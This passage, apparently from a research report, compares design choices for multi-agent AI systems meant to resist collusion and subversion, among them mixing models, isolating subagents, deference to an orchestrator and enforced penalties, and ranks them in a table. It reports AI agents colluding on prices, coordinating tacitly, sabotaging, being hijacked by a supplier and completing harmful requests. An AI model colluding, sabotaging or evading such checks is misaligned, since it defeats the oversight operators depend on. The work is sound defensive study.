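The evidence on whether combining different models helps is mixed. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' markets without rules, the collusion level averaged 2.98 when both firms ran on the same model and 3.22 when they ran on models from different companies. Keppo and colleagues likewise found that combining a large and a small model barely lowered prices. But at the error correlations in the *SynthAVE* study (0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families), five scorers from one family are worth about 1.6 independent scorers, and five from different families about 2.1, so mixing families helps a little.

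Mixing models also makes scores less consistent. One model may give a 7 where another would give an 8, which matters if the models don't all score every supplier. A single deviating scorer is also harder to spot in a mixed panel. If a company adds a weaker model for variety, that model may be the one supplier B can most easily manipulate.

### Isolation and useful cooperation

Cutting off communication between subagents prevents explicit agreements but not tacit coordination. Anthropic's simulated sellers still matched prices after losing every direct channel. Making agents' messages public can also weaken collusion, as it did in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments.

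Isolation can also make the work worse. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. The agents, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Isolated agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

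That comparison exaggerates the benefit of cooperation, because about half of the group's findings were outside the core code that the isolated agents had to search. Within the core code, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. But the two methods had only 12 findings in common, and the cooperating agents had built tools for one another and begun to specialise, which isolated agents can't do.

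Sharing information also helped with legitimate work in one of Hagag and colleagues' tests. When the agents in the browser mesh could see the group's full history, they completed 97.6% of legitimate tasks, up from 81%, while harmful completions barely changed, from 7% to 8%. In the desktop mesh, harmful completions rose from 13.6% to 18.2%, and in the coding mesh they fell from 20.6% to 15%.

Isolating the supplier scorers does little harm as long as each reads every document. As a compromise, all five could submit their scores before they can talk, then discuss the evidence where the orchestrator can read everything. The orchestrator would keep the scores from before and after the discussion, so it could see which scorers changed their scores and what argument preceded each change.

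### Deference to the orchestrator

Training subagents to defer to the orchestrator would reduce subversion, but it would also make them more willing to carry out its mistakes. In one of Hagag and colleagues' coding arrangements, the system refused only 13.8% of harmful requests at the planning stage. The specialist subagents refused a further 38.8% after receiving their instructions, and fully deferential ones would have carried out those requests too.

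An orchestrator can also be wrong without being malicious. If it forgets that the company distrusts suppliers with only one factory, or if supplier B has hijacked it, obedient scorers will help produce the wrong answer. They can prevent this without subverting the orchestrator by refusing openly or explaining their objection in the report, provided the orchestrator can't delete the objection before a person sees it. Deference is therefore safer if it rules out secret changes to the result but allows open refusal.

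### The designs ranked by evidence

The results for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 suggest that changing the model often made more difference than rearranging the team. The ranking below covers choices an operator can make without retraining a model. It places choices tested against deliberate or tacit collusion above those tested against other failures, so enforced penalties and public messages come before the final check, even though the fixer's recovery was nearly complete.

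| Rank | Design | Best evidence that it helps | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties enforced by a program | Less collusion in all six model combinations | Outcome measures overlap with the signs that triggered penalties |
| 2 | Making private messages public | Large fall in coalition advantage over 40 pairs of runs | Researchers had told the agents to collude |
| 3 | A final check with power to repair | Almost full recovery from sabotage | One saboteur and short coding problems |
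| 4 | Keeping interacting groups small | Shared biases grew with group size in four models | Agents earned points only by agreeing |
| 5 | Mixing models | Somewhat less correlated errors in one study | No reduction in collusion between mixed pairs of firms |
| 6 | Changing the hierarchy's shape | Large effects on harmful requests | The best shape depended on the task |
| 7 | Making the orchestrator visible | A difference on one language-based index | One model, and an index that is hard to interpret |
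| 8 | Paying checkers to report | Tirole's theory of human organisations | No experiment with AI agents |
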